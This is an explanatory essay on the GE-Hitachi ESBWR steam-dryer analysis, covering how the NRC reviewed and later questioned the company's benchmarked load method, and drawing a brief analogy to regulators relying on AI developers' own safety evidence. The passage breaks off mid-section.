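# Checking safety evidence that developers produce themselves: the GE-Hitachi steam-dryer case and AI regulation

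## The steam-dryer case and why regulators rely on applicants' analyses

The GE-Hitachi steam-dryer case was a dispute over safety evidence that a reactor designer had written about its own product. On 23 January 2014, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a settlement with GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy (GEH) in *General Electric Hitachi Nuclear Energy Americas Agrees to Pay $2.7 Million*. The government alleged that GEH had concealed known flaws in its analysis of the steam dryer, a component of its new Economic Simplified Boiling-Water Reactor (ESBWR), and had falsely claimed to have analysed the dryer to the applicable standards and checked its model against reliable data. GEH allegedly made these claims to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which approves or rejects reactor designs in the United States, and to the Department of Energy, which funded up to half the cost of developing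 and certifying the design between 2007 and 2012. LeRay Dandy, a former GEH employee, had brought the allegations in a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a statute on fraud against the federal government. GEH agreed to pay $2.7 million but denied the allegations (Associated Press, 2014), and no court determined liability.

In ENR's *GE Hitachi agrees to settle over allegations of nuclear design flaw*, a GEH spokesman said the company settled so that the NRC could concentrate on licensing the reactor. The company's statement in World Nuclear News' *GEH agrees settlement over allegations* referred to its working relationship with the government, particularly the NRC. A company that needs its regulator's approval might settle for such reasons whether or not the allegations were true, so the payment proves little. The NRC's own papers establish the narrower point that the analysis contained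 errors and the agency's staff accepted it before finding them. AI developers now also write safety evidence about their own products for regulators to read, and those regulators could likewise accept an analysis before finding its errors.

### What a steam dryer does, and how one can fail

In a boiling-water reactor, the nuclear core boils water inside a steel vessel, and the steam drives a turbine. The ESBWR is a large reactor of this type, with an output of 1,594 megawatts of electricity according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Certifies GE-Hitachi New Reactor Design* (2014). Water circulates through its core without pumps, and its safety systems would cool the reactor after an accident without anyone intervening.

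Steam leaves the core full of water droplets, and too much moisture damages a turbine. Vertical tubes called separators remove many of the droplets before the steam enters the dryer, which the Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), an American advocacy group, described as "a metal maze". Wet steam strikes the dryer's vanes, and the water drains back into the vessel. Droplets normally make up less than 0.1 percent of the outgoing steam. The ESBWR's dryer consists of several banks of these vanes on a common frame, which rests on brackets on the vessel wall. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Final Safety Evaluation Report*, GEH started from the dryer of an earlier design, the Advanced Boiling-Water Reactor, and extended the banks to fit a wider vessel and carry more steam. The NRC treated the new dryer as a prototype. Nobody had built an ESBWR, so the case for its dryer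 had to start from predictions rather than measurements.

The NRC does not class the dryer as safety-related, because a plant does not need it to prevent an accident or limit its consequences. The agency still expected a dryer to stay in one piece and shed no loose parts, since it sits inside the reactor vessel, upstream of the steam lines (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2003).

The operator of Quad Cities, a two-reactor plant in Illinois, had raised the power of Unit 2 by 17.8 percent, which made the steam flow faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2002-26, Supplement 2* (2004) describes what followed. In June 2002 a cover plate broke off the steam dryer, and the steam swept pieces of it down a main steam line. The operator fitted thicker plates with stronger welds. A year later it had to shut the reactor down again, and found cracks about 90 inches long through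 the dryer's outer wall. The likely cause of the damage on Unit 2 was fatigue, with the steam flow making the metal vibrate until repeated small stresses cracked it. In November 2003 a piece of Unit 1's dryer, about 6.5 by 9 inches, was missing, and the operator could not find it. Marks on a pump's impeller suggested that the metal had passed through the pump, and the operator concluded that it had ended up at the bottom of the reactor vessel.

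The NRC thought it very unlikely that loose parts would interfere with the safe shutdown of a plant. But it acknowledged that operators and the agency itself had given less attention to components outside the safety-related class when plants prepared to run at higher power. It later revised its guidance and asked applicants to show by analysis that a dryer would survive the fluctuating pressures of normal operation. For the ESBWR, GEH did this with its own method, the Plant Based Load Evaluation (PBLE), which estimates those pressures from measurements taken at working plants.

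### How a design wins certification

Design certification is the NRC's approval of a standard reactor design, issued as a regulation. US federal regulations define a standard design as one that companies can use at many sites "without reopening or repeating the review". A utility that wants to build the reactor cites the certified design, submits no further safety information about it, and addresses only issues specific to its site. By 2014, five applications for new plants had cited the ESBWR, and two were still active. A mistake in the certified analysis could therefore affect every plant that relied on it.

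The applicant must show that its design is safe. The eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information* requires an application to contain enough design information for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to settle all safety questions about the design before it grants the certificate. Another NRC rule requires the information to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". In NRC hearings, the agency's *Burden of proof* rule normally places the burden on the applicant. Certification is a rulemaking, not a hearing, so that rule does not strictly apply, but the practical effect is much the same because the NRC has no basis for certifying a design that the applicant has not shown to be safe.

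The ESBWR review went roughly as follows. GEH wrote a design control document describing the whole reactor and supported it with technical reports on particular methods. NRC staff read these and sent GEH requests for additional information, which are formal written questions that an applicant must answer. They also met with the company, sometimes in closed session when trade secrets came up, and then wrote a safety evaluation. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews the staff's work. The NRC published a proposed rule for public comment. Its *Economic Simplified Boiling-Water Reactor Design Certification* (2014) records ten comments from the public, none of them about the dryer analysis.

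Staff also have two stronger tools. They can audit the company's work on site, as they did over the dryer in March 2012, and they can run their own calculations. In the ESBWR review, they doubted whether the cooling system for the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor vessel, would keep the pressure down from the third day to the thirtieth after a major loss of cooling water. GEH added fans and hydrogen-removal devices and submitted new results, and the NRC's own calculations agreed with GEH's. For the dryer, the NRC describes reviewing the method that GEH set out in the design control document and four technical reports. In March 2011 the staff judged that method technically sound and conservative.

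### Why the applicant writes the analysis

To do all of this analysis itself, an agency would need to know the design as well as the designers did, and in this case the designers began with much more experience. GEH said that its dryers had worked well around the world for more than 50 years, and it had the engineers and computer models behind them in-house. The agency would also have to pay a second team to repeat the first team's work. Even with GEH doing the analysis, certification took nine years, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

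Much of the data is also a trade secret. The NRC staff based their findings on the proprietary versions of GEH's reports, while the public versions leave the commercially sensitive passages blank. Fifty non-public documents became binding requirements of the design. A company will show such material to a regulator that is bound to keep it confidential, but it has good reason to resist giving it to an outside firm that might also work for a competitor. Secrecy also limited outside scrutiny, because the NRC staff were almost the only people outside GEH who could check the full analysis without applying to see the closed documents.

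Regulators also rely on applicants' analyses because whoever designs a reactor should be responsible for it. If NRC staff had written the dryer analysis, they would later have had to judge their own work, and GEH could have blamed the agency for any failure. This reason probably matters more than the others, because a larger budget would buy the regulator more engineers and computing but would not change who should be responsible for the design.

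The drawback of this arrangement is that the reviewer sees only what the applicant chose to write down. For example, engineers benchmark a model by comparing its predictions with measurements from a real plant to learn how wrong the model is. If a company reports a small average error, the reviewer can't tell from that figure whether its engineers made the comparison once or made it five ways and kept the most flattering result. The reviewer would have to guess that the other four results exist before asking about them.

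Later events in the ESBWR case partly support this. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff were already preparing the final rule in late 2011 when the dryer problems came up, according to a short December 2014 notice with the same title as the rule. Another company had used the same GEH method in an application to raise the power of an operating plant, and the information came from that application. In a January 2012 letter, quoted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ESBWR Design Certification* (2014), the agency told GEH of errors in the benchmarking and in several modelling parameters, and put the certification on hold. It later withdrew its own evaluations of GEH's original dryer reports.

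So the review did catch the errors, and it caught them before anyone had built an ESBWR. But it did so partly through good timing. Had the other application arrived a year or two later, the certification rule might already have been in force. The NRC also remained dependent on GEH for the repair. Michael Mayfield, a senior official at the agency, said that it had spent 2012 and 2013 making sure it had all the necessary information from the company, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. (World Nuclear News blamed the lawsuit for the two-year delay. The NRC was the body that stopped the clock, and the reason it gave was the errors.)

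### Error, carelessness and concealment

A wrong number in a safety report can result from honest error, careless checking or knowing concealment, and the regulator receives the same report in each case. In a hypothetical case of honest error, an engineer misreads the calibration of a pressure sensor in a way that a competent colleague would also have missed. Checking is careless if the company's procedures call for a second engineer to repeat the comparison and nobody does. It is knowing concealment if someone repeats the comparison and learns that the model understates the pressures, but the company submits the old figures anyway.

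These faults differ in who knew what, and when. The evidence for that is in emails, drafts and people's memories inside the company, where a reviewer of the finished report does not normally look. The public record of the dryer case does not settle the question. In the passage it published from its 2012 letter, the NRC described errors and made no accusation about intent. The Justice Department alleged that GEH knew of the flaws. GEH denied it, and the case settled before a court could weigh the evidence.

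The distinction matters because a check that works against one fault may do little against another. An independent calculation will catch a wrong answer, whatever its cause, if the person doing it has the right inputs. Inspecting a company's quality assurance, as the NRC did at GEH in April 2012, can reveal careless checking. But someone intent on concealment can supply false inputs and tidy paperwork, and the regulator may then depend on an employee who has seen the originals and is willing to talk. Penalties should also reflect the type of fault, because punishing honest mistakes as if they were fraud would encourage companies to keep fewer records.

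### Safety cases, for reactors and for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. GEH's dryer analysis had that form, whatever the NRC's rules call it. GEH claimed that the dryer would hold together at full power over its working life, and supported the claim with predicted pressures, a benchmark of the method used to predict them, and a calculation of the resulting stresses in the metal. An error in any of these can undermine the argument. For example, if the benchmark is wrong, the stress results can be wrong even when the stress calculation is done correctly.

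A company that develops an advanced AI model is in much the same position as GEH was. It has the model, the training records, and the people who understand both. Thorough testing is expensive, many of the details are trade secrets, and there is the same good argument that whoever builds the system should have to show that it is safe. A regulator will therefore tend to receive test results that the developer produced, selected and wrote up. Like the NRC, it will find it hard to judge the work from its author's description and, if a result turns out to be wrong, to tell a mistake from a lie.

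### Chronology

- 24 August 2005: GEH applies to the NRC for certification of the ESBWR.
- 9 March 2011: NRC staff issue a favourable safety report.
- Late 2011: NRC staff identify problems with the dryer analysis while preparing the final rule.
- 19 January 2012: the NRC tells GEH that the rulemaking is on hold.
- 23 January 2014: the Justice Department announces the $2.7 million settlement.
- 14 November 2014: the rule certifying the ESBWR takes effect.

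## How the steam-dryer load analysis worked

GEH had to predict how hard steam would shake an unbuilt dryer, and whether decades of shaking would crack the metal. Its PBLE method estimated the pressures on the dryer, and a separate structural model converted them into stresses. GEH withdrew its original reports on the method after the errors were discovered. Its public reports from 2013 and the NRC's 2014 evaluation describe the corrected version. According to Nuclear Engineering International, that version resolved the NRC's concerns.

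### Why steam makes a dryer vibrate

Part of the load on a steam dryer comes from ordinary turbulence. This part rises with the square of the steam's speed, as John Hosler of the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, explained in *When is a BWR like a Coke bottle?* (Nuclear Engineering International, 2010). A 20 percent increase in flow therefore raises it by about 44 percent.

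Resonance is harder to anticipate. Safety valves sit on short side pipes, called standpipes, along each main steam line. Steam rushing past the mouth of a standpipe sheds vortices from the upstream edge. If the vortices form at the natural frequency of the steam inside the standpipe, the steam's oscillation builds up. Hosler compared this to blowing across the top of a bottle, which sounds a note only if you blow at the right speed. The resulting pressure waves travel back up the steam line into the reactor vessel and strike the dryer.

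A standpipe is closed at the valve end, so its lowest note has a wavelength four times the length of the pipe. The frequency is

f = c / (4L)

where c is the speed of sound in the steam and L is the length of the standpipe. As an illustration, at 490 metres per second a standpipe 0.8 metres long would resonate at about 153 cycles per second, or 153 hertz (Hz). A plant can run for decades below the speed that excites this note and then reach it after a modest increase in power. Its past record would give no warning.

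Something like this happened at Quad Cities Unit 2, which returned to the grid at higher power on 5 March 2002 after nearly 30 years at or below its original limit. Operators shut the unit down on 29 March because vibration had caused leaks in the turbine's control system. During the restart on 2 April, vibration broke a drain line on a steam pipe. Insulation and some of the vibration monitors had already fallen off the pipes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Snap, Crackle, & Pop* (2004) argued against such power increases, but it took its chronology from NRC inspection reports and the operator's event reports.

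On 7 June the indicated flow in one of the four steam lines rose from 2.95 to 3.05 million pounds per hour, while the flow in the other three fell. A hole in the dryer was letting steam take a shorter path to the nearest line. By 18 June the steam was carrying four or five times its usual moisture, and the moisture doubled over the next two days. Operators reduced power but did not shut the reactor down for repairs until 11 July. Workers later found metal fragments in a flow instrument on a steam line and on the inlet screen of a turbine valve.

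Exelon, the operator, blamed the industry's lack of experience with such failures, and gave the same explanation when the dryer cracked again in 2003. By March 2004, some of the plates added in the 2003 repair had cracked too. The repairs had strengthened the dryer without removing the source of the vibration. Exelon eventually replaced the dryers in both units and fitted the standpipes with side branches, which changed the pipes' natural frequency and damped the pressure waves. Hosler called the side branches very effective. He also said that serious fatigue cracking of dryers was rare and that no other plant had had failures comparable to those at Quad Cities.

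GEH intended to design this resonance out of the ESBWR. According to the NRC's *Advanced Supplemental Safety Evaluation Report for the Economic Simplified Boiling-Water Reactor*, steam would move through the main lines at an average of 47 metres per second, compared with 62 at Quad Cities. A lower speed doesn't guarantee that resonance is avoided, because it also depends on the dimensions of the standpipes. The Advanced Boiling-Water Reactor in Japan, with a steam speed of 46 metres per second, had begun to show a weaker form of resonance at about 200 Hz. GEH calculated that in the ESBWR both forms would begin only above the normal steam flow. Even if that was right, the dryer still had to withstand turbulence and any other pressure waves that reached it.

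### Working back from a few sensors

GE Hitachi's *ESBWR Steam Dryer Acoustic Load Definition* (2013) acknowledged that no purely analytical method could predict these loads accurately. PBLE therefore works backwards from measurements in three steps.

First, sensors on the dryer of an operating plant record how the pressure fluctuates. Engineers then split the recordings into frequencies and analyze each one separately.

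Second, an acoustic model infers what could have produced those pressures. Four steam lines leave the vessel, each through an opening called a nozzle, and PBLE represents the disturbances as four vibrating sources, one at each nozzle. At each frequency,

p = Hq

where p is the list of pressures at the sensors and q is the list of the four unknown sources. Each entry of H is the pressure that one unit of a particular source would produce at a particular sensor. With eight sensors, H has eight rows and four columns. Its entries are complex numbers, because they describe the timing of each oscillation as well as its size.

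H comes from a computer model of sound waves in the steam at the top of the vessel. GE Hitachi's *ESBWR Steam Dryer* (2013) describes the system of equations that the software solves, which in simplified form is

(K + iωC − ω²M)P = F

P is the pressure at every point of the model, and K, C and M are the steam's stiffness, damping and inertia matrices. The symbol ω is 2π times the frequency, and F is the push from steam moving at the boundaries. Solving the equations with a unit source at one nozzle gives one column of H.

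The engineers know p from the sensors and H from the model, so they can solve for q. Eight equations in four unknowns rarely have an exact solution. The textbook remedy is to choose the q that makes the sum of the squared differences between p and Hq as small as possible, which gives

q = (HᴴH)⁻¹Hᴴp

where Hᴴ is H with its rows and columns exchanged and the sign of each imaginary part reversed. GEH's own formula is blank in the public version of its report, but the NRC described the same general approach, an inversion that uses more sensors than there are unknown sources.

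The analysis uses extra sensors because the inversion can magnify small errors. In an invented case with two nozzles and two sensors, one unit of source at nozzle A produces a pressure of 1 at the first sensor and 0.9 at the second, and one unit at nozzle B produces 0.9 and 1. If both sources have a strength of 1, both sensors should read 1.9. If the first sensor reads 1.8 instead, about 5 percent too low, the equations give strengths of 0.47 for A and 1.47 for B. At a point on the dryer where one unit of source at A produces a pressure of 1 and one unit at B produces 0.2, the predicted pressure is then 0.77. The true pressure is 1.2, so a 5 percent error at one sensor has caused a 36 percent error in the prediction.

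This happens because the two nozzles produce nearly the same pattern at the two sensors, which makes the nozzles hard to tell apart. GEH calculated a "singularity factor" to find frequencies at which the inversion would be unstable. It reported that eight or more sensors on the outer hoods, the plates that face the steam nozzles, were enough to avoid the problem.

Third, the model runs forwards, using the known q to calculate the pressure over the whole dryer, including the places without sensors. It calculates the pressure on both sides of each plate because the difference between them bends the metal.

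The result depends on several approximations. The model treats the tops of the steam separators as if they absorbed all the sound that reached them, and it uses an approximate rule for how sound reflects from the bubbly surface of the water. The NRC considered these choices reasonable because comparison with a real dryer would reveal the error they caused, so the case for accepting them relies heavily on that comparison.

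No ESBWR dryer existed to measure, so GEH also needed loads from other plants. It proposed using measurements from two operating plants that covered the worst low-frequency and high-frequency loads yet seen. It would then check that the resulting loads exceeded those on the Advanced Boiling-Water Reactor, scaled up for the ESBWR's 15 percent greater steam flow. In GEH's example, which covered a single location on the lower part of the dryer, the projected load was about 50 percent above the scaled-up load. The NRC found the procedure conservative but noted that nobody had yet determined the actual loads.

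### How fine the model must be

The acoustic model divides the steam into small blocks, called elements, and calculates the pressure at points on each one. If the elements are too large, the model can't follow the rise and fall of a wave and will get its shape and timing wrong. The common rule, which the NRC applied here, is at least six elements per wavelength. The largest permissible element is therefore

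h = c / (6f)

GEH ran the model up to 250 Hz because measurements at operating plants had shown no significant pressure peaks on dryers above that frequency. It took the speed of sound from standard steam tables. Slides by GE Hitachi (2013) give the conditions in a boiling-water reactor as about 70 bar and 288 °C, where the speed of sound is roughly 490 metres per second. At 250 Hz the wavelength is 490 / 250, or 1.96 metres, and the largest element is about 0.33 metres across.

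With 0.5-metre elements instead, the model would satisfy the rule only up to about 163 Hz. At 200 Hz, where the Japanese reactor had shown resonance, it would have fewer than five elements per wavelength. Its predictions could still look good in a comparison limited to low frequencies. A coarse mesh is somewhat tempting because halving the element size in all three dimensions produces eight times as many elements.

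The speed of sound depends on how wet the steam is, so the model uses different values inside the dryer and above it. If the speed is set 5 percent too high, the modeled resonances of the steam space are also 5 percent too high, and a peak at 150 Hz appears at about 158 Hz. Under NRC guidance, which GE Hitachi reproduced in its report, applicants should not change the speed from plant to plant. They should base it on the temperature and wetness of the steam. An engineer who could adjust the speed freely might match the measurements at each plant without learning how well the model would predict those at the next plant.

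### From pressure to stress

GEH's structural model is a second set of elements, representing the dryer's metal. It applies the fluctuating pressures to the dryer and calculates how the plates vibrate and what stresses result. The plates also have natural frequencies, and a plate responds strongly when the pressure fluctuates at one of them. If the model's value for a natural frequency is slightly too high or too low, it can miss that response altogether. GEH therefore stretched and compressed the pressure record in steps of 2.5 percent, repeated the calculation for each version, and used the worst results.

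Cracks tend to start at welds and sharp corners, where stress changes over short distances. GEH refines the mesh there until the calculated stress stops changing. If it keeps changing, GEH either extrapolates to an element size of zero or builds a more detailed model of that part. GEH also multiplies the stress at welds by a fatigue factor. In one of its methods for fillet welds, which join plates at an angle, the factor is 4, so a stress of 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi) in the plate counts as 4,000 psi at the weld.

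These corrections matter because the strain gauges, which measure how much the metal stretches, are away from the welds, in places where the strain varies gently. A model can match their readings well and still be wrong at a weld. GEH applies a separate correction for this. GE Hitachi's *GEH Response for RAIs 3.9-299 through 3.9-303* records that NRC staff observed that the structural report did not explicitly state how and when GEH would apply that correction. GEH revised the report.

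### Bias, uncertainty and the fatigue limit

GEH benchmarks the whole chain of calculations against strains and accelerations measured on a real dryer. For each sensor, one can write the error as

e = (measured − predicted) / predicted

The bias is the average of these errors, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the average. Both are necessary because a model that is 20 percent too low at one sensor and 20 percent too high at another has zero bias, although both predictions are wrong. GEH calculates separate values for different frequencies and for the upper and lower parts of the dryer.

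The NRC preferred this end-to-end comparison to estimating the error of each step and combining the estimates. The comparison can capture effects that the acoustic model leaves out, such as boiling water buffeting the dryer's skirt. But errors in two steps may cancel on the dryer used for the benchmark and add up on a dryer of a different shape. The corrected method has some protection against this, because GEH leaves the calculated stress unchanged if the benchmark shows that the model overstates the response.

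GEH uses one standard deviation for the uncertainty, which the NRC called atypical. Most standards use two, which covers about 95 percent of the variation. The NRC put the coverage of one standard deviation at 75 percent. (For normally distributed errors, 68 percent lie within one standard deviation of the average, and 84 percent lie below the upper end of that range.) Some underpredictions will therefore remain after the correction. The NRC accepted this partly because the extra safety margin exceeded the underpredictions left in the later comparison with the Grand Gulf plant.

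That margin is relative to a fatigue limit of 13,600 psi (93.7 megapascals). The limit applies to alternating stress, which is how far the stress swings above and below its average. The limit corresponds to about 100 billion cycles on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' fatigue curve. A plate that vibrates 50 times a second goes through nearly that many cycles in 60 years, the dryer's design life.

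GEH divides the limit by the highest adjusted stress to obtain the minimum alternating stress ratio:

ratio = 13,600 psi / adjusted stress

The design must have a ratio of at least 2, so the adjusted stress can't exceed 6,800 psi. Once measurements are available from the dryer of a running ESBWR, a ratio of 1 is enough.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented and the method is simplified, but they show how much depends on the benchmark. Suppose the structural model calculates a stress of 4,000 psi at a weld. The benchmark shows that the model underpredicts by 20 percent on average, with an uncertainty of 30 percent. Adding the two corrections gives

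4,000 × (1 + 0.20 + 0.30) = 6,000 psi

and 13,600 / 6,000 is 2.27, so the dryer passes. Now suppose the benchmark was wrong and the true underprediction is 60 percent:

4,000 × (1 + 0.60 + 0.30) = 7,600 psi

| | Reported benchmark | Correct benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated stress | 4,000 psi | 4,000 psi |
| Correction for bias | 800 psi | 2,400 psi |
| Correction for uncertainty | 1,200 psi | 1,200 psi |
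| Adjusted stress | 6,000 psi | 7,600 psi |
| Ratio to the fatigue limit | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| Required ratio of 2 | Pass | Fail |

The design and its calculated stress are the same, and only the benchmark is different. A reviewer who repeated the arithmetic in the first column would get 6,000 psi and find no error.

With these numbers, the dryer passes as long as the underprediction is no more than 40 percent. Multiplying the corrections instead of adding them gives ratios of 2.18 and 1.63, which does not change the verdict. Failing the test does not mean the dryer would crack, since 7,600 psi is still well below 13,600 psi, but the dryer would have less margin than the NRC had required, and the NRC would not know it.

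Leaving out a few sensors could produce such an error. Suppose the model underpredicts by 10, 20, 30, 110 and 130 percent at five sensors, an average of 60 percent. If an engineer decides the last two sensors are faulty and excludes them, the average falls to 20 percent. The spread also shrinks, so the effect on the adjusted stress would be larger than in the table. The engineer might be right, since instruments inside a reactor do fail. To judge the decision, a reviewer would need to know that there were originally five sensors and why two were excluded. This example is hypothetical and does not describe what GEH did.

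### What a reader could not check from the report

For the ESBWR, the NRC had no final stress to check. GE Hitachi stated in its December 2013 structural report that neither the dryer's loads nor its detailed design was final, so the report described only the approach and the criteria. GE Hitachi demonstrated the method on another plant's dryer in the separate PBLE report. The NRC was therefore judging whether the method would give a sound answer later.

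The public could check very little of the analysis. The public version of GE Hitachi's PBLE report leaves blank the formula for the sources, the mesh requirement, the sensor locations, the tables of bias and uncertainty, and the stress results. It includes the statement that the predicted pressures were "generally conservative", but the plots that would support this are blank.

NRC staff had the complete version. Even so, they could not have confirmed the following inputs by reading it, without the underlying recordings and computer files or new measurements:

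- **The sensor readings.** A plotted curve looks the same whether or not someone calibrated the sensor correctly.
- **The choice of recordings.** GEH ran its benchmark on short intervals from much longer records. It chose intervals with high loads and added a correction for the rest, but checking that choice requires the full records.
- **The properties of the steam.** A report can give the right speed of sound and damping while the input file contains different values.
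- **The mesh.** The report can state the rule of six elements per wavelength, but only the model itself shows whether every part of it complies.
- **The natural frequencies of the finished dryer.** These depend on how the manufacturer builds and welds it. GEH planned to measure them by vibrating the completed dryer before it went into service.
- **Comparisons left out of the report.** Other sensors, intervals or settings might have given worse agreement.

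## How the errors were found and what the regulator then required

In December 2011, NRC staff lost confidence in GEH's benchmark after looking at pictures of the computer model behind it. They were reviewing a different application at the time and had approved the method for the ESBWR nine months earlier.

### Checks in 2008 and 2009

A subcontractor, LMS, built the acoustic model of Quad Cities for GEH, using its own software, and also checked it. In 2008 an LMS checker noted small differences between the geometry of the model and that of the plant. The responsible engineer, the checker and a manager resolved these to their own satisfaction, and LMS approved the model as accurate enough for benchmarking. This account comes from *Response to Request for Additional Information Regarding Extended Power Uprate* (Krupa, 2012), in which Michael Krupa defended the model on behalf of Entergy, which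 owned a plant whose new dryer depended on it. LMS worked under GEH's quality assurance program, but everyone who wrote, checked or approved the model worked for LMS.

The NRC had a chance to examine the benchmark in August 2009, when two of its staff and two contractors from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, spent a day with 11 GEH employees at GEH's offices in Wilmington, North Carolina. *Report of the August 25, 2009, and September 9, 2009, Regulatory Audit* (Cruz Perez, 2009) listed 16 follow-up items, several of which concerned PBLE. For example, GEH had calculated separate bias and uncertainty values for different frequencies but had not committed to using them in the ESBWR design.

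The public version of the audit report lists no fault in the Quad Cities mesh. The auditors had one day for all the components inside the reactor vessel, and their main task was to confirm that GEH was following the methods described in its own documents. A company can pass that check even if the benchmark behind its method is wrong.

### The Grand Gulf review

In September 2010 Entergy asked the NRC for permission to raise the heat output of its Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi by 13 percent, from 3,898 to 4,408 megawatts. GEH had used PBLE to predict the loads on the replacement dryer planned for the plant.

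For Grand Gulf, GEH inferred those loads from sensors on the steam lines, whereas the ESBWR version of PBLE uses sensors on a dryer. This difference matters for one of the errors, which arose because the elements of the acoustic model could not form a perfect circle, so the model's nozzles differed slightly in area from the real ones. Krupa argued that this does not affect results based on dryer sensors, and the algebra supports this. If the model overstates everything a nozzle contributes by 5 percent, the inversion makes the source about 5 percent too weak, and the two errors cancel when the model calculates loads from that source. Steam-line sensors measure the source separately, so the error remains.

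NRC staff raised a problem with the nozzle area in a September 2011 audit, and GEH rescaled the model's responses to correct it. At the same audit, the staff pointed out that GEH had benchmarked PBLE only against pressures on the outside of the dryer, not against the pressure difference between the outside and inside. GEH calculated an additional uncertainty to account for this.

These findings did not stop the ESBWR. According to the NRC's *Economic Simplified Boiling Water Reactor Design Certification Rulemaking Schedule* (2012), the agency told GEH on 15 November 2011 that it expected to send the final rule to its commissioners in January and publish it in May.

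Three weeks later, on 7 December, NRC staff interviewed GEH's engineers in Wilmington. GEH had already given them the files behind the benchmark, including the LMS checkers' comments, and it now showed them images and cutaway views of the Quad Cities Unit 2 model. The staff wrote afterwards that they could "no longer confirm the conservatism" of the PBLE approach. They gave these reasons:

- Many of the acoustic elements were too large to follow pressure waves at the higher frequencies.
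- The mesh around the steam-line nozzles, where PBLE places its sources, was too coarse and possibly inaccurate.
- The acoustic model and the structural model disagreed in several places.
- Many of the narrow spaces between the banks of vanes were only one element wide. A simple element of that kind can represent only a straight-line change in pressure from one side of the gap to the other.

The staff asked Entergy for a corrected benchmark, and for a second one based on measurements from a dryer at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Entergy would have to use the worse of the two results. It would also have to redo the Grand Gulf dryer analysis from the beginning, because the combined effect of several errors might differ from the sum of their separate effects.

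### Entergy's defense of the benchmark

Krupa replied in February 2012 that GEH had already dealt with all of this. By Krupa's account, the staff had known about the large elements for some time. A table in one of GEH's reports gave the mesh sizes, and the staff had asked about one line of it. The two sides had then agreed that future models must meet the element-size rule everywhere, but that GEH need not redo the Quad Cities benchmark. If this is right, the report had disclosed at least part of the problem, and the staff had accepted GEH's explanation but changed their minds after seeing the model.

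Krupa also argued that the coarse mesh made the final answer safer. The mesh had produced lower loads at high frequencies, so the benchmark showed a larger underprediction, which led to a larger correction. GEH then applied that correction to a finer model of Grand Gulf, which needed a smaller one. In an invented example, the true pressure is 100, the coarse model predicts 70 and the finer model predicts 90. Correcting the coarse model takes an increase of 43 percent, and applying the same increase to the finer model raises its prediction to 129.

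This works only where the coarse model's prediction is too low. If it predicted 105 at some other frequency, the benchmark would lead to no increase, and the finer model's 90 would not be corrected. A coarse mesh can cause this because it moves resonances to slightly wrong frequencies, which makes the prediction too low at one frequency and too high at the next. Krupa answered that the structural analysis already allowed for small shifts, since GEH stretched and compressed the pressure record and used the worst result. That answer is reasonable for small shifts, but it does not cover the other faults the staff had listed, or the possibility that several faults together would have a larger effect than each one separately.

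Entergy declined to redo the benchmarks. Krupa expected the work to take extensive effort and have "only a small impact". Entergy offered instead to put sensors on the new dryer and measure the loads as the plant raised its power. Measurements on the dryer itself are better evidence than a benchmark on another plant's dryer, but the NRC would get them only once the dryer was in service. When the agency approved the power increase on 18 July 2012, it made a full reanalysis based on Grand Gulf's own measurements a condition of the license.

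### The hold on the ESBWR

The NRC put the certification on hold on 19 January 2012, six weeks after the Wilmington visit. In its letter, the agency named four GEH dryer reports whose approval the errors might undermine. Its safety evaluation of the ESBWR relied on all four.

GEH disagreed at a public meeting on 31 January. Its slides, *ESBWR Steam Dryer Meeting* (2012), list five issues from the letter: the mesh, the area of the steam lines in the model, inconsistencies between models, "alternate benchmarking results", and the accuracy of strain gauges. The fourth may refer to a Susquehanna benchmark that GEH had done internally but not used for Grand Gulf. Krupa maintained that the results were comparable to those from Quad Cities, and that GEH had discussed them with NRC staff in 2009.

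GEH argued that the rulemaking "need not be delayed", because it did not expect the issues to change the dryer's design and because later tests would verify the dryer anyway. The second argument has some force, since the first ESBWR was always going to have a fully instrumented dryer and a serious underprediction would probably have shown up during its startup. But GEH planned to monitor later ESBWRs with instruments on the steam lines alone, so their operators would have depended on a model to work out what was happening at the dryer. A certified rule would also have been harder to correct than a draft.

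### The March audit and the April inspection

NRC staff audited the dryer method at Wilmington in March 2012 and completed their report in May. The audit led to a long series of questions, and GEH was still sending answers in December 2013, which the NRC (2013) filed under the audit's name.

In the inspection of 16–20 April, a five-person team instead examined whether GEH's quality assurance met federal requirements, mainly in the design of racks for storing nuclear fuel, but also in work on steam dryers. The NRC (2012) cited three violations, all at Severity Level IV, the lowest of its four levels.

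The first concerned software for the fuel racks. A Spanish contractor, ENSA, had validated a structural analysis program called ANSYS by comparing its results with target values. ENSA had not said in advance how close the results had to be, explained why the results were acceptable, or worked out the bias and uncertainty to apply in later calculations. GEH had audited ENSA but had not noticed these omissions.

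The second violation did involve dryers, some of which had welds that did not extend through the full thickness of the joint. GEH had concluded in January 2012 that any loose parts from these dryers would not create a substantial safety hazard. The inspectors found that GEH had not shown by analysis that the welds would hold, and had not considered where the welds were or how likely they were to crack. GEH promised an evaluation of one plant's replacement dryer by June 2013 and finished it nine months late. Head (2014) reported in *Completion of Corrective Actions* that the dryer was still fit for operation at higher power.

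The third was GEH's failure to keep a commitment it made after an earlier violation. It had promised to revise its audit procedure by 29 May 2009 so that auditors would have criteria suited to each type of software, but it had still not done so in April 2012.

Otherwise, the inspectors concluded that GEH's quality assurance policies complied with the rules and that its staff applied them effectively. The NRC cautioned that the inspection was limited in scope and was not an endorsement of the whole program.

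None of the three violations concerned the Quad Cities benchmark. Such an inspection checks whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, and by Krupa's account the benchmark had been through the normal procedure. LMS had a checker's comments on file, a response to each, and a manager's approval. An inspector who looked only for those records would have found them in order. The ENSA violation is closer to the dryer problem because it also involved a computer model whose users did not know how large its errors might be.

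### What the sensors at Grand Gulf measured

Entergy recorded data from the new dryer at 100, 105, 110 and 113 percent of the plant's old power limit. It sent the NRC its reanalysis in December 2012.

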